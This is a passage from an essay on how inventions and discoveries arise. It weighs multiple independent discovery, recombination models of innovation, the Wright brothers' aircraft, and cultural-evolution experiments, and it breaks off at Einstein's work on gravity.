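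Church and Turing are a good example, since each reached the result without the other. The DNA example is much weaker. Franklin and Gosling's paper appeared in the same issue of *Nature* as Watson and Crick's, but Watson and Crick had seen Franklin's X-ray results before they built their model, so the two teams did not find the double helix separately. The heading of the paper's figure states that multiple discoveries "are not independent", which is awkward for an argument that relies on independent discovery.

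The long tails do not support inevitability in general, and they may count against it. They probably arise because some discoveries are much easier to make than others, or have many more people pursuing them. If half of all possible discoveries have a mean of 0.1 discoverers and the other half a mean of 1.9, the average is still 1, but discoveries with four or more discoverers are about three times as common as in the table for a single mean of 1. The share that nobody makes rises from 37% to 53%, because nearly all of the half with the lower mean goes undiscovered. For any given average, a more uneven spread of chances leaves more discoveries unmade.

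The way the 624 cases were chosen also favours Merton. Li and colleagues looked only at influential papers, and Clancy reports that independent discovery is more common for big ideas than for others. All four collections consist of multiples, so they can't show how many breakthroughs had no one else close to making them. They do give good reason to think that some discoveries, such as those credited to six or nine people, were very likely to be made by someone. We need a different kind of evidence to tell whether the same is true of discoveries credited to one person.

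## The view that inventing is combining existing parts

If inventors work by arranging existing parts in new ways, more of them should be able to make a given invention once its parts are available, as happened with the telephone. This seems to favour Merton, because people who share the same parts should often make the same thing. But even a few hundred parts can be arranged in so many ways that inventors should also miss nearly all of the arrangements.

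### Ogburn, Schumpeter, Usher and Arthur

Ogburn defined invention as "the combination of known elements into a new element". According to *Innovation Without the Word*, philosophers such as John Locke and David Hume had much earlier explained imagination as joining simple ideas into complex ones. One of Ogburn's examples was the telegraph. Electricity, coils, batteries and circuits were already familiar, and even the newer features, the sounding device and the code, had predecessors in the electric bell and the alphabet.

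In 1922 Ogburn compared the growth of tools and machines to compound interest, because each invention becomes a part that later inventors can use. He expected real growth to be more uneven, because some inventions, such as the steam engine, lead to far more new ones than most do, and because people forget how to make things. He said much less about how people recognize that two things can be usefully combined.

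The Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter (1934), in *The Theory of Economic Development*, applied the idea to whole economies. He thought development consisted mainly in "employing existing resources in a different way". His "new combinations" included opening a new market or reorganising an industry, so they did not have to contain a new device. He also separated the person who thinks of a combination from the entrepreneur who puts it to use. *The Essential Joseph Schumpeter* (Sobel and Clemens, 2022) gives the example of Sam Panopoulos, who is often credited with cooking the first Hawaiian pizza, at a restaurant in Ontario in 1962. By Schumpeter's distinction, Gray thought of a telephone but was not the entrepreneur who put it to use.

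The economic historian Abbott Payson Usher tried to describe the step that Ogburn had left out. In *A History of Mechanical Inventions* (1929, revised 1954), he borrowed from Gestalt psychologists, who studied how people suddenly see a pattern as a whole, and called invention a process of cumulative synthesis. First, someone notices that an existing method is unsatisfactory. Then chance or earlier work brings everything needed for a solution into that person's view, which Usher called setting the stage. An act of insight follows, and then a long period of critical revision, in which people make the invention work. Gray's telephone fits this sequence closely up to the last step. The boys with their cans set the stage, and Gray saw how to use a rheostat he already knew, but he dropped the project before revising anything. Usher's account explains how a culture can have all the parts of an invention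 for years without producing it, because nobody has them all in mind at once.

In *An Experiment in Evolution*, an excerpt from his book *The Nature of Technology* (2009), the economist W. Brian Arthur treats technologies as combinations whose parts are themselves technologies. A jet engine contains a compressor, which contains blades and bearings, and so on. This explains how a few simple devices can lead to very complicated ones. *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model* (Arthur and Polak, 2004) gives the example of radio. In 1912 engineers joined the triode valve to other circuit parts to make an amplifier. The amplifier made it possible to build the oscillator, which generates a steady wave. Engineers could then use amplifiers and oscillators to build a device that shifts a signal's frequency, and later radio transmitters and receivers.

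### When ideas outnumber the people who can test them

If every invention becomes a part, the number of possible combinations should grow faster than the number of inventions. In *Recombinant Growth*, Weitzman (1998) worked out what this implies for economic growth. He compared inventors to plant breeders who cross existing varieties to get new ones. With *A* ideas, the number of different pairs is *A*(*A* − 1)/2, so 100 ideas give 4,950 pairs.

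An essay on models of this kind, *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, follows the process round by round. It assumes that researchers test every new pair and that 1% of them turn out to be useful. The useful ones join the stock and can be paired in the next round. Rounding down each time gives these figures:

| Round | Ideas at the start | New pairs to test | Useful new ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
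| 1 | 100 | 4,950 | 49 |
| 2 | 149 | 6,076 | 60 |
| 3 | 209 | 10,710 | 107 |
| 4 | 316 | 28,034 | 280 |
| 5 | 596 | 127,540 | 1,275 |
| 6 | 1,871 | 1,572,075 | 15,720 |
| 7 | 17,591 | 152,963,460 | 1,529,634, if anyone could test them all |

Growth is modest for several rounds and then becomes extremely fast. If each test cost a million dollars, the whole output of the United States in 2020, about $21 trillion, would pay for 21 million tests. The sixth round would cost less than a tenth of that output, but the seventh would cost more than seven times as much as the whole output.

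Weitzman's equations, which Tsur and Zemel (2006), in *Endogenous Recombinant Growth*, restate compactly, show what happens next. Let *H* be the number of new pairs and *R* the total spending on research, so that each pair gets *R*/*H*. Let π(*R*/*H*) be the chance that a pair with that much spending becomes a useful idea. The number of new ideas is then

$$\Delta A = H\,\pi\!\left(\frac{R}{H}\right)$$

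The chance π is zero when nobody spends anything, and it rises with spending, usually by less and less. Once *H* is enormous, each pair gets a tiny amount, and for tiny amounts the chance is almost proportional to the money. So π(*R*/*H*) is close to π′(0) × *R*/*H*, where π′(0) is the chance that the first dollar buys. Multiplying by *H* gives

$$\Delta A \approx \pi'(0)\,R$$

and the number of pairs has cancelled out. If the first dollar buys a one-in-a-million chance, then $50 million buys about 50 new ideas, whether researchers spread it over a million pairs or a billion. Weitzman concluded that growth is limited less by people's ability to generate new ideas than by their ability to turn potential ideas into usable ones.

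Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, points out that the number of combinations grows so fast in Weitzman's model that it plays almost no formal role in the growth rate, which is odd for a theory of combination. Jones lets combinations vary in quality instead of sorting them into useful and useless. If quality follows a bell curve centred on zero, a researcher has to look at about two combinations to beat a quality of 0, about six to beat 1, and more than three million to beat 5. The rapid increase in combinations can offset this difficulty and produce steady economic growth, but only if researchers can look through them at no cost and spend money on the promising ones alone.

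The mathematician Henri Poincaré described something like this effortless sorting when he wrote that sterile combinations never even occurred to him. If he was right about himself, much of an inventor's ability lies in never considering most possible combinations. Neither model explains how anyone does this. The models are also weak evidence that inventors work by combination, because economists designed them to reproduce the steady growth they already knew about.

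### Circuits wired at random

Weitzman assumed that some combinations would work. Arthur and the computer scientist Wolfgang Polak built a small computer simulation that could check which ones did. Its technologies were logic circuits, which turn true or false inputs into true or false outputs. The simulation started with only one circuit, the NAND gate, whose output is false only when both its inputs are true.

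Arthur and Polak gave the program a fixed list of needed functions, ranging from turning true into false to adding two eight-digit binary numbers. At each step the program chose up to twelve parts, wired them together at random, and compared the outputs with every function on the list. It kept a circuit that came closer to one of those functions than any earlier circuit had, or that did the same job with fewer parts, and could then use it as a single part in later steps. It also removed circuits that no longer had any use.

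In 250,000 steps, runs of the program produced circuits that compare two four-digit binary numbers and circuits that add them. With a shorter list, chosen to help with addition, the program built an eight-digit adder within 64,000 steps. An eight-digit adder has 16 inputs and 9 outputs. Only one of the more than 10^177,554 possible functions of that size adds correctly, so a program that wired gates together from scratch each time would practically never find it.

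Arthur and Polak's program found it because it could build simpler circuits first. The most important of these was the full adder, which adds two binary digits and a carry from the previous column. When they took the full adder off the list of needs, the program failed to build even a two-digit adder in a million steps. The program also built on circuits that were only partly correct. In one run it kept a circuit that got two of the three digits of a two-digit sum right, and later corrected the third by adding more parts. The program did worse when Arthur and Polak replaced the intermediate goals with arbitrary functions of the same size. Arthur concludes that radar might not have developed without radio, and without people who wanted to communicate by radio.

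Arthur and Polak ran the program many times from the same starting point. Arthur reports that the same simple circuits emerged in different runs, though in a different order, and that the program often built the complicated ones from different parts. Each run also left some complicated needs unmet, and these varied from run to run. If the runs were separate civilisations, their simple inventions would be multiples and some of their complicated ones would be singletons.

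The comparison with real invention is limited, because Arthur and Polak wrote the list of needs knowing which functions would be useful. Any logical function can be built from NAND gates, so the eight-digit adder was possible from the first step. The experiment shows that combining parts can produce very complicated things if the steps are small enough, but it can't show what happens when an inventor needs something that nobody has yet observed.

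### The Wright brothers' aircraft

Wilbur and Orville Wright, who made bicycles in Dayton, Ohio, began by collecting what other people knew. In May 1899 Wilbur asked the Smithsonian Institution for its publications on flight, saying he hoped to use what was already known and then "add my mite". The brothers read about Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer who had made about two thousand glides before a crash killed him in 1896. They also read Octave Chanute, an American engineer who had built a glider with two wings, one above the other, braced like a railway bridge.

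| Problem | Inherited | Adapted | Found out themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | Chanute's braced double wing | The same bracing, without some of the wires so that the wings could twist | How far the wings could twist and stay strong |
| Lift | Curved wings and Lilienthal's tables of how much they lift | A wind tunnel, which others had used since the 1870s, with balances made from hacksaw blades and spoke wire | Which wing shapes lift best, and a better figure for air pressure |
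| Steering | Rudders, and the observation that birds twist their wing tips | A twisting wing worked by wires from the pilot's hips | That a twisted wing also drags, so a pilot needs a rudder that moves |
| Power | Petrol engines and chain drives | A light engine that their mechanic, Charles Taylor, built in six weeks | How to calculate the shape of a propeller |

In the bicycle shop in 1899, Wilbur was holding an empty inner-tube box when he noticed that he could twist its ends in opposite directions without crushing it. This gave him the idea of twisting the wings. If a braced double wing could twist the same way, one side would meet the air at a steeper angle and rise, and the aircraft would tilt. The episode is an excellent example of what Usher called an act of insight.

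Two years later the brothers had to do a different kind of work, because their 1901 glider produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated. Engineers calculated lift by multiplying the wing's area, the square of its speed, a number for the wing's shape, and a number for the pressure of moving air. For the last number, the Wrights had used the traditional value of 0.005, which dated from the eighteenth century. They measured their own glider and worked out a value of about 0.0033, so the old one had inflated their predictions by half. Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian, had already used a lower figure. Existing knowledge therefore included both a wrong number and a better one, and the Wrights could tell which to trust only by measuring.

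The rest of the shortfall came mainly from applying Lilienthal's numbers to a wing of different proportions. In the autumn of 1901 the Wrights built a wind tunnel about six feet long and tested as many as two hundred small metal wings in it. They learned that long, narrow wings lift much more efficiently than short, wide ones, so they gave their 1902 glider longer, narrower wings.

That glider had the lift they expected, but it had another problem. When they twisted the wings, the wing that rose also met more resistance, so it fell behind and the nose swung the wrong way. A fixed fin at the back helped, but it also caused spins. Orville suggested making the fin movable, and Wilbur suggested linking it to the wires that twisted the wings. Every part of the solution was familiar, since ships had had rudders for centuries. But the brothers had not known that tilting an aircraft would turn its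 nose the other way, and they could learn this only by flying one.

The Wright brothers expected to borrow a propeller theory from ship designers but found none they could use, so they worked out their own by treating each blade as a wing that travels in a spiral. Their theory still combined ideas they already had, including their own wind-tunnel results, but it took them months of argument to develop.

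On 17 December 1903 the Wright brothers flew four times, the longest flight lasting 59 seconds. Almost every object in their aircraft fits the view that inventing is combining existing parts. But the wind tunnel readings were new, and the aircraft would probably not have flown without them.

### Why some combinations are made twice and most are never made

Anyone could have read Lilienthal and Chanute, and petrol engines were for sale. If inventors combine existing parts, other people should have been building aircraft at the same time as the Wrights, and they were. Langley's machine, which had a much more powerful engine than the Wrights', fell into the Potomac River on launching nine days before the Wrights flew.

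But shared parts are not enough to produce multiples. Suppose two inventors each test fifty pairs of ideas at random. With 100 ideas there are 4,950 pairs, so they will test an average of about 0.5 pairs in common (50 × 50 / 4,950). With the 17,591 ideas of the seventh round in the table above, the chance that they test even one pair in common is about one in 60,000. If inventors combined ideas at random, multiples should have become extremely rare as the stock of knowledge grew. Since historians find so many from recent centuries, something must lead inventors to try the same combinations.

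The most likely reason that inventors independently arrive at the same combination is that they share problems as well as parts. Bell and Gray, for example, shared the problem of crowded telegraph wires. A new part also narrows the search, because people who already have a problem will try the new part on it. In Arthur and Polak's simulation, versions of the OR circuit with three, four and five inputs came soon after the basic one. Multiples should therefore cluster shortly after an important part appears, in fields where many people want the same thing. In the Poisson model, the average number of discoverers would be high for these few combinations and almost zero for the rest.

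*Taking a stab at some psychohistory* puts the number of ways to choose a group of any size from 266 ideas at about 10^80, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Nearly all these groups are worthless, but if even a tiny fraction are good, there are far more good ones than people will ever examine.

Some useful combinations also seem to have been made long after their parts became available. Joseph and Étienne Montgolfier's balloon of 1783 was a bag of cloth and paper filled with hot air, and people had had cloth, paper and fire for centuries. Ogburn might have replied that some further condition was missing. A simpler explanation is that hardly anyone had tried, perhaps because nobody had a pressing use for a balloon.

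People can also lose a combination after making it. In 1868 an Englishman, Matthew Boulton, patented hinged surfaces for keeping an aircraft level. They do the same job as the Wrights' twisting wings, and most aircraft have them today. But there were no aircraft to fit them to at the time, and his patent had little influence on the people who later built aircraft.

### Whether everything is a combination

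Merton's theory could explain any singleton, and the theory of combination has a similar weakness, since it seems able to explain any invention. *Hamlet* is a combination of letters, and the Wrights' corrected figure for air pressure is a combination of digits. If a historian can choose the parts afterwards and make them as small as necessary, no invention could count against the theory.

The best reply is to fix the parts beforehand, for example by requiring them to be things that people at the time recognised and used, such as a rheostat or a braced wing. Under this requirement, Gray's telephone counts as a combination of existing parts, but the discovery of oxygen does not. The claim that inventions are combinations is then true of many inventions, false of others, and partly true of some, such as the Wrights'. Researchers have done something similar on a large scale by treating patent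 categories or cited journals as the parts.

Arthur replies that the parts come from earlier technologies and, ultimately, from natural effects that people have learned to use. In 1895 Wilhelm Röntgen was experimenting with a glass tube of a kind that many physicists owned when he noticed a screen glowing across the room. The tube and the screen were already familiar, but the X-rays that made the screen glow were a new discovery. Within months doctors were combining them with photography. Arthur and Polak therefore qualify their claim that technology creates itself. It holds only if people use existing devices to capture new effects, and only if one leaves out the human activity of doing so. This narrows the theory but makes it more believable. The stock of knowledge grows through observation, which is sometimes unexpected, as well as through combination.

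Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Innovation by Displacement*, object to the theory for a different reason. They accept that joining distant ideas can produce something new, but think it rarely produces a breakthrough. They give the example of an imaginary "microwave TV", which would replace neither the microwave nor the television. Turing's 1936 paper on computation, by contrast, had only seven references, all to standard works of mathematics and logic, and it changed what logicians meant by a procedure. This is a good objection to the advice that scientists should search as widely as possible, but a weaker one to Ogburn, who never required the parts to come from far apart.

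In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished three kinds of creativity, a distinction that bears on Turing's case. People can put familiar ideas together in unfamiliar ways, as a poet does with an image. They can explore a way of thinking that has definite rules, as a chess player does when looking for a new opening. Or they can change the rules and have ideas that were impossible before. One of her examples of the third kind was geometry without Euclid's axiom on parallel lines. Under that axiom, a mathematician can combine theorems indefinitely and never reach a triangle whose angles add up to less than 180 degrees.

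The computer scientist Geraint Wiggins later argued that changing the rules is also a kind of exploration, a search among sets of rules. Dropping an axiom, for example, is a known operation, and one can describe it as a move in a larger space that already existed. Boden's distinction still helps explain difficulty, because a person who has worked inside the smaller space for years may not know that the larger one exists.

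Her example also shows that more than one person can independently make a discovery that changes the rules, since the new geometry is one of Ogburn and Thomas's multiples. About a century before Bolyai and Lobachevsky, the Italian priest Giovanni Saccheri assumed that Euclid's axiom was false and derived many of the same theorems. He hoped to find a contradiction that would prove Euclid right, and in 1733 he announced that he had found one.

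## The view that individual ingenuity rests on inherited culture

Saccheri had learned enough mathematics to derive theorems of a new geometry, but he had also learned that Euclid must be right. People get their ideas about what makes sense from their culture, along with its facts and tools. The anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Robert Boyd and the psychologist Michael Muthukrishna think that learning from others explains most of what looks like individual cleverness. In their view, people cope with new situations mainly by using what others have taught them, and would be nearly helpless without it.

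### Societies as brains

In *Innovation in the collective brain*, Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016) compare a society to a brain and its members to neurons. People usually choose to copy someone successful or popular, but they copy imperfectly. Most of their mistakes make things worse, but a few make them better, and later learners copy those. Over many generations this can produce techniques that nobody designed or could work out alone. Muthukrishna and Henrich call a population that learns this way a *collective brain* and think innovation is something the population does.

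"Innovation in the collective brain" names luck, recombination and small improvements as the main sources of new ideas. Charles Goodyear accidentally let rubber touch a hot stove and saw that it toughened instead of melting. Darwin and Wallace, who independently proposed natural selection, had both read Thomas Malthus on population and Robert Chambers's popular book on evolution, and both had travelled among islands. At least 22 people had made incandescent light bulbs before Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan, who usually get the credit.

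Muthukrishna and Henrich admit that they rely on examples like these because nobody has analysed a random sample of innovations. The examples also leave room for individual ability. Goodyear recognised what had happened on the stove because he had visited a rubber company and knew what was wrong with its products. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* makes a stronger claim, that people's partial understanding of causes can guide small improvements but large leaps rarely come from reasoning about causes.

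In *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), the psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that people also get some of their mental skills from their culture. She uses reading as her model. Writing is only about five thousand years old, too recent for genes to have adapted to it, yet learning to read makes part of the visual system specialise in words. Heyes thinks children acquire imitation, the ability to work out what others are thinking, and even language in much the same way, by using general learning abilities to learn from the people around them.

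Much of the dispute over whether imitation is inborn concerns whether newborns can do it. Early experiments seemed to find that they copied an adult who stuck out a tongue. A 2016 study by Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues followed 106 infants through their first nine weeks and found no sign that they copied any gesture, although defenders of inborn imitation objected to how the team ran the tests. Heyes's case that such abilities are learned is weaker for language, because many linguists think children could not learn grammar without some inborn preparation.

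Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023), in *What makes us smart*, make the related claim that political, legal and scientific institutions encourage some ways of reasoning and suppress others. If they and Heyes are right, an inventor's insight depends on culture even when none of its content does. But a learned skill can still lead to something new, just as anyone who has learned to read can read an entirely new sentence.

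### Explorers who starved

Muthukrishna and Henrich point out that explorers have often died in places where local people lived well. Henrich describes several cases in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015).

In April 1861 Robert Burke, William Wills and John King returned to Cooper Creek, in the Australian interior, after crossing the continent almost to the north coast. Their support party had left that morning. The Yandruwandha people, who lived along the creek, gave them fish and cakes made from a fern called nardoo. Burke fell out with the Yandruwandha and fired at them, and the three men began making their own nardoo cakes. Wills wrote in his diary that he liked the cakes but that they gave him no nourishment. Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and the Yandruwandha ground it with plenty of water, which probably removed much of the danger. Burke and Wills died within about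 ten weeks of their return. King went to the Yandruwandha, who fed him until a rescue party arrived in September.

The three men knew which plant to gather and had eaten the finished cakes. They did not know that the way of preparing it mattered, and they could not have discovered this from its taste.

The larger disaster of John Franklin's expedition is harder to interpret. Franklin sailed from England in 1845 with 128 men to look for a passage through the Canadian Arctic. Ice trapped both his ships near King William Island, and everyone died, although Inuit lived in the region by hunting seals and caribou. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island from 1903 and did well, partly because the Inuit taught him how to dress and travel there. But Amundsen had only six companions, and the land probably could not have fed more than a hundred sick men, even if they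 had known everything the Inuit knew.

The people in these stories had only a few desperate months to invent what they needed, so their failures do not show what they could have worked out in several years with enough to eat. The first humans to reach central Australia or the Arctic had nobody to ask, and they or their descendants learned to live there. Henrich would answer that this took many people and many generations, with each generation keeping what had worked.

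People who inherit such techniques may understand them only partly. Arizona State University's *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021) describes interviews with 64 skilled bow-makers, aged 15 to 77, among the Hadza of Tanzania, who live partly by hunting and gathering. Jacob Harris and Brian Wood asked them how small changes would affect a bow, such as whether a longer distance between string and wood would make the arrow faster. The bow-makers understood some of these trade-offs and got others wrong, and the older ones knew no more than the younger ones. Some of their design choices seemed to follow custom. So people can make an excellent bow with only a partial grasp of its mechanics.

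### The tools the Tasmanians lost

If a society holds more knowledge than any of its members could recover alone, it should also be able to lose some of it. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia more than ten thousand years ago. By the time Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had one of the simplest toolkits ever recorded. Archaeologists have found that their ancestors made bone points and caught fish, and that both practices disappeared about 3,500 years ago.

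Henrich proposed an explanation in 2004. Suppose everyone tries to copy the most skilled person, whose skill is *z*. Copying is difficult, so a typical learner falls short by an amount α. Learners also vary, and β measures by how much. With only a few learners, even the best of them will probably be worse than the person they copied. With many, somebody is likely to get lucky and do better, and the next generation will copy that person. For the bell-like curve with a long upper tail that Henrich used, the average change in skill per generation is

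$$\Delta \bar z = -\alpha + \beta\,(\ln N + 0.577)$$

where *N* is the number of learners and ln is the natural logarithm. Skill grows only if *N* is larger than *e*^(α/β − 0.577). The ratio α/β expresses how hard the skill is to copy compared with how much learners vary.

| Difficulty of the skill (α/β) | Learners needed to keep it from declining |
|---|---|
| 5 | 83 |
| 7 | 616 |
| 8 | 1,674 |
| 9 | 4,550 |
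| 10 | 12,367 |

Each extra unit of difficulty multiplies the required population by about 2.7. Henrich estimated the Tasmanian population at about 4,000. A population of that size could keep a skill of difficulty 8 but would slowly lose one of difficulty 9, so the model predicts that an isolated island will lose its hardest techniques and keep its easy ones.

Critics disputed both the Tasmanian example and the model. The anthropologist Dwight Read argued in 2006 that the Tasmanians had the tools their environment required, and that foragers elsewhere make elaborate equipment mainly where food is risky to get. On this view, the Tasmanians may have given up fishing because other food gave a better return for the effort. In 2016 Krist Vaesen and colleagues objected that the model assumes everyone copies the single best person, which real learners seldom do, and that population size is a poor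 predictor of how complex hunter-gatherers' tools are. On the other side, Muthukrishna and Henrich cite a comparison of Pacific islands by Michelle Kline and Boyd, which found that islands with more people and more contact with other islands had more kinds of tools, and more complex ones.

The Tasmanian case is weak evidence by itself because it involves only one island and nobody has measured α or β for a bone point. A ratio of 9 fits the loss and a ratio of 8 does not, so the model can fit either outcome, much as Ogburn could always suppose that a missing condition had delayed the wheel. The model is more useful for its general result that a population's size can affect how much it knows even if all its members are equally clever.

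### Groups that seldom meet

Henrich's model suggests that more contact is always better, because it gives each learner more people to copy. Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, tested this with a computer game in which groups of six people tried to make a medicine against a virus. Players started with six ingredients and combined three at a time. Two of the 56 possible combinations produced a new ingredient, and each began a separate line of better medicines and further ingredients. After the third step on each line, a player could progress only by combining the two.

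In some groups, every player saw what the other five had made after each of the 72 trials. In others, the players worked in pairs, and a player occasionally visited another pair. The fully connected groups did better at first, but none reached the third step on both lines. Among the partly connected groups, 58% did, and all of those went on to combine the two lines.

The players who saw everything copied whoever was ahead. In almost 70% of cases they took up a useful new ingredient within two trials of its discovery. The whole group therefore soon followed one line, and leaving it would have meant accepting worse medicines for a while. The pairs often followed different lines because they did not know what the others were doing. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* describes a comparable arrangement among the BaYaka, hunter-gatherers of the Congo basin. It reports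 that they use 32 medicinal plants and that no individual knew all of them.

Derex and Boyd acknowledge that an earlier experiment found the opposite. Its players searched a map for the best spot and could jump anywhere on it, so a group that settled on a poor spot could easily leave. Derex and Boyd designed their game so that some discoveries depend on earlier ones, which is truer of technology, but they also decided in advance that the two lines would fit together. Their players also forgot nothing, whereas small isolated groups in a real population would lose some of their skills, so the best amount of contact probably lies between isolation and full contact.

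The result complicates the usual interpretation of multiple independent discoveries. If two people find the same thing because they read the same journals, that shared reading helped them both, but it may also have kept them from looking elsewhere.

### Wheels that improve without anyone knowing why

In 2019 Maxime Derex, Boyd and two colleagues published the best-known test of whether technology can improve without understanding. They built a wheel with four spokes and a movable weight on each, and asked French students to make it roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. Two things determine its speed, and students rarely know them. Weights close to the axle make the wheel easier to spin, and an uneven arrangement can give it a push at the start if the heavier part starts high and on the downhill side.

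The students worked in 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts, then passed the last two arrangements and their speeds to the next student in the chain. On their final attempts, the first students averaged about 124 metres per hour and the fifth students about 146. The fastest possible speed was about 154. After their attempts, the students looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which wheel in each pair would be faster. The first students got 4.6 right on average, and the fifth students got 4.5.

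In another 14 chains, students also passed on a written theory. This made almost no difference to speed, and most of the theories were incomplete or wrong. Students who inherited a theory about only one of the two factors tended to explore only that factor, and they understood the other less well than students who had inherited no theory. As with Saccheri, what they had learned made some possibilities harder to see.

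François Osiurak, a psychologist at Lyon, was finishing an article arguing the opposite when he read this. In *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, he says that he and his colleagues noticed a problem with the test. For each pair, students could also answer that there was no difference, which was always wrong, so students who expected all three answers to be equally common would have lost about a third of the marks. The Lyon team rebuilt the wheel, wrote longer tests without that option, and added a control group who had never used the wheel. In their chains, understanding rose along with the wheel's speed.

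The faulty option would have lowered everyone's scores. That can't by itself explain why scores stayed flat across generations, but it could have hidden a small rise. Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) ran a third version with 90 people in Gothenburg, reported in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*. Wheels again got faster, and scores on the prediction test rose only slightly. The quality of the written theories, which the team marked from 0 to 4, rose by about 0.4 per generation until the fourth. Better theories were associated with faster wheels, but scores on the prediction test were unrelated to either.

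Högberg and colleagues conclude that the original test measured the wrong thing, because students had practised building wheels but were tested on comparing pictures. This criticism is reasonable, and the same doubt applies to asking a Hadza bow-maker what would happen to an imaginary bow. But the result from Högberg and colleagues does not show that understanding made the wheels faster. A student who inherits a fast wheel can write down where its weights are, so better wheels could equally have led to better theories.

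Together, the three experiments are strong evidence that a chain of people can improve a device far beyond what they can explain. They don't show that understanding is useless, though. In the 2019 experiment, students tended to put the heavier side where it would help, so they had some useful intuition before they inherited anything.

### The case for technical reasoning

In *The elephant in the room*, Osiurak and Reynaud argue that most accounts of how technology accumulates focus on teaching and imitation and neglect non-social skills, especially *technical reasoning*. This is the ability to think about the physical properties of objects and to apply what one learns in one situation to another.

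People can only copy what already exists, and any device can be changed in an enormous number of ways, so somebody has to decide which changes are worth trying. *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture* describes an experiment in which people wove baskets. It credits reasoning about cause and effect with letting complete beginners plan a basket and letting people who worked alone improve theirs over several attempts. The same reasoning may let someone who finds a discarded tool work out how its owner made it.

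Individual ingenuity may even be part of copying. In *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations*, people received only partial or damaged information about what their predecessors had done. If they had just been copying, errors should have accumulated. Instead, the device they were working on improved, their understanding rose, and their solutions became more alike over the generations. They seem to have repaired what they inherited, and they converged, producing multiples on a small scale, because the laws of physics favoured the same solutions in every case.

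Reasoning matters most when a technique stops working. People in many places remove the poison from manioc by a long series of steps they cannot explain, and Henrich uses this as evidence that understanding is unnecessary. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* replies that following steps without understanding them works only as long as conditions stay the same. If the usual materials run out, only someone who knows what each step is for can find a substitute. The Wright brothers could not learn why their 1901 glider lacked lift by copying Lilienthal, so they had to find the cause themselves.

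Defenders of the collective brain can answer that the Wrights had also inherited the wind tunnel, the arithmetic and the habit of testing one thing at a time. This is true, but the theory becomes very hard to refute if every general method of reasoning counts as culture, because no inventor could then do anything that inherited culture did not supply. In *Cumulative Culture* (March 2026), Derex treated as an open question whether the accumulation of technology depends on causal reasoning or merely goes faster with it. He also mentioned a newer proposal that human culture is special because it keeps producing new kinds of things, which may require people to set new goals and see analogies.

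### Problems that nobody has taught

To tell whether somebody is reusing inherited methods, an investigator would have to list the methods that person has learned, then set a problem where those methods fail or mislead. If the person still does better than others with the same training and can predict what will happen when the conditions change, the methods alone do not explain the success. Few experiments come close to this, but two recent ones show how much people depend on what they already know.

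In *Semantic knowledge guides innovation and drives cultural evolution*, Yaman, Tian and Lindström (2025) had 1,243 people play a game of combining items to make new ones. A player with ten items has 285 possible combinations. In half the conditions, the items were pictures of familiar things, such as a stone and a branch, which together with other items might make an axe. The other half had the same rules but used abstract symbols instead of pictures. People played alone or in groups of six, where they could copy one another.

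When people working alone had pictures, they made about 40% more discoveries than a program that combined items at random, but with symbols they did no better than the program. Groups that had pictures found about 70% more distinct items than groups that had symbols, and the gap was wider in groups whose members copied one another more. People who had pictures were also less random in what they repeated, and they tried a narrower set of combinations that seemed to make sense.

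This helps to explain why inventors with thousands of possible combinations keep trying the same ones, a question the models of recombination left open. People who have grown up with the same objects share expectations about what goes with what. The experiment is less informative about reasoning. The symbols hid the only clue to the rules, which was that they followed the uses of real objects, so participants had little to reason from except a few lucky successes. A chemist with an unlabelled powder, by contrast, can heat it and learn from the result.

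*Cognitive appeal promotes the persistence of inefficient solutions* (Saral, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when familiar ideas mislead. In the experiment, 480 people in chains of four generations fed nine virtual plants with blue, yellow or red nutrients. Red cost five times as much as blue and worked no better, so the best solution was one blue dose for each plant. Scores rose by about 17 points per generation in the half of the chains where the plants were grey, but did not improve significantly in the half where they were coloured. Many people matched the nutrients to the plants' colours, giving red to red plants and a mixture of red and blue to purple ones. This cost about five times as much as the best solution.

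Here people did apply old knowledge to a new domain, and it made them perform worse. People in both groups chose to learn from high scorers about equally often, but this did not help the coloured chains catch up, because they had tried too few alternatives. About 52% of their solutions were unique, compared with 78% for the grey plants. A single test of blue on a red plant might have given them a hint, although the scores included random noise and each person had only six trials.

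A fire at Mann Gulch, Montana, comes closer to testing this view than laboratory cases do. On 5 August 1949, a grass fire chased 16 firefighters up a slope. Their foreman, Wagner Dodge, stopped, lit the grass in front of him, and lay down in the ashes, where the main fire had nothing left to burn. He called to his men to join him, but none did, and 13 of them died. Dodge later told investigators that nobody had taught him to do this and that it had seemed logical. All the men knew that fire can't cross burned ground, but only Dodge drew the conclusion, with no time for trial and error and nobody to copy. However, he had more experience than his men, and his own testimony is the only evidence of what he was thinking. People on the Great Plains had also been lighting such fires to escape larger ones for generations.

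## The view that some insights had no second discoverer

Wagner Dodge may have worked out his escape fire by himself, but he was not the first person to light one. For a few discoveries, historians have found no second discoverer. Merton could reply that others would have got there if publication had not stopped them, so these cases count against him only if there is some sign that the others were not close. Historians may search letters and notebooks and find nobody else working towards the result. The ideas it combined may have been available for so long that many people had the chance to make the discovery and missed it. Or the result may have gone unread for years, so that it could not have stopped anyone.

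### General relativity

In 1907 Albert Einstein agreed to write a review of special relativity, his 1905 theory of how measurements of time and distance depend on motion. He could fit every branch of physics to it except gravity. When he adapted Newton's theory in the obvious way, a body's rate of fall depended on how fast it was moving sideways. This contradicted Galileo's observation that all bodies fall at the same rate.

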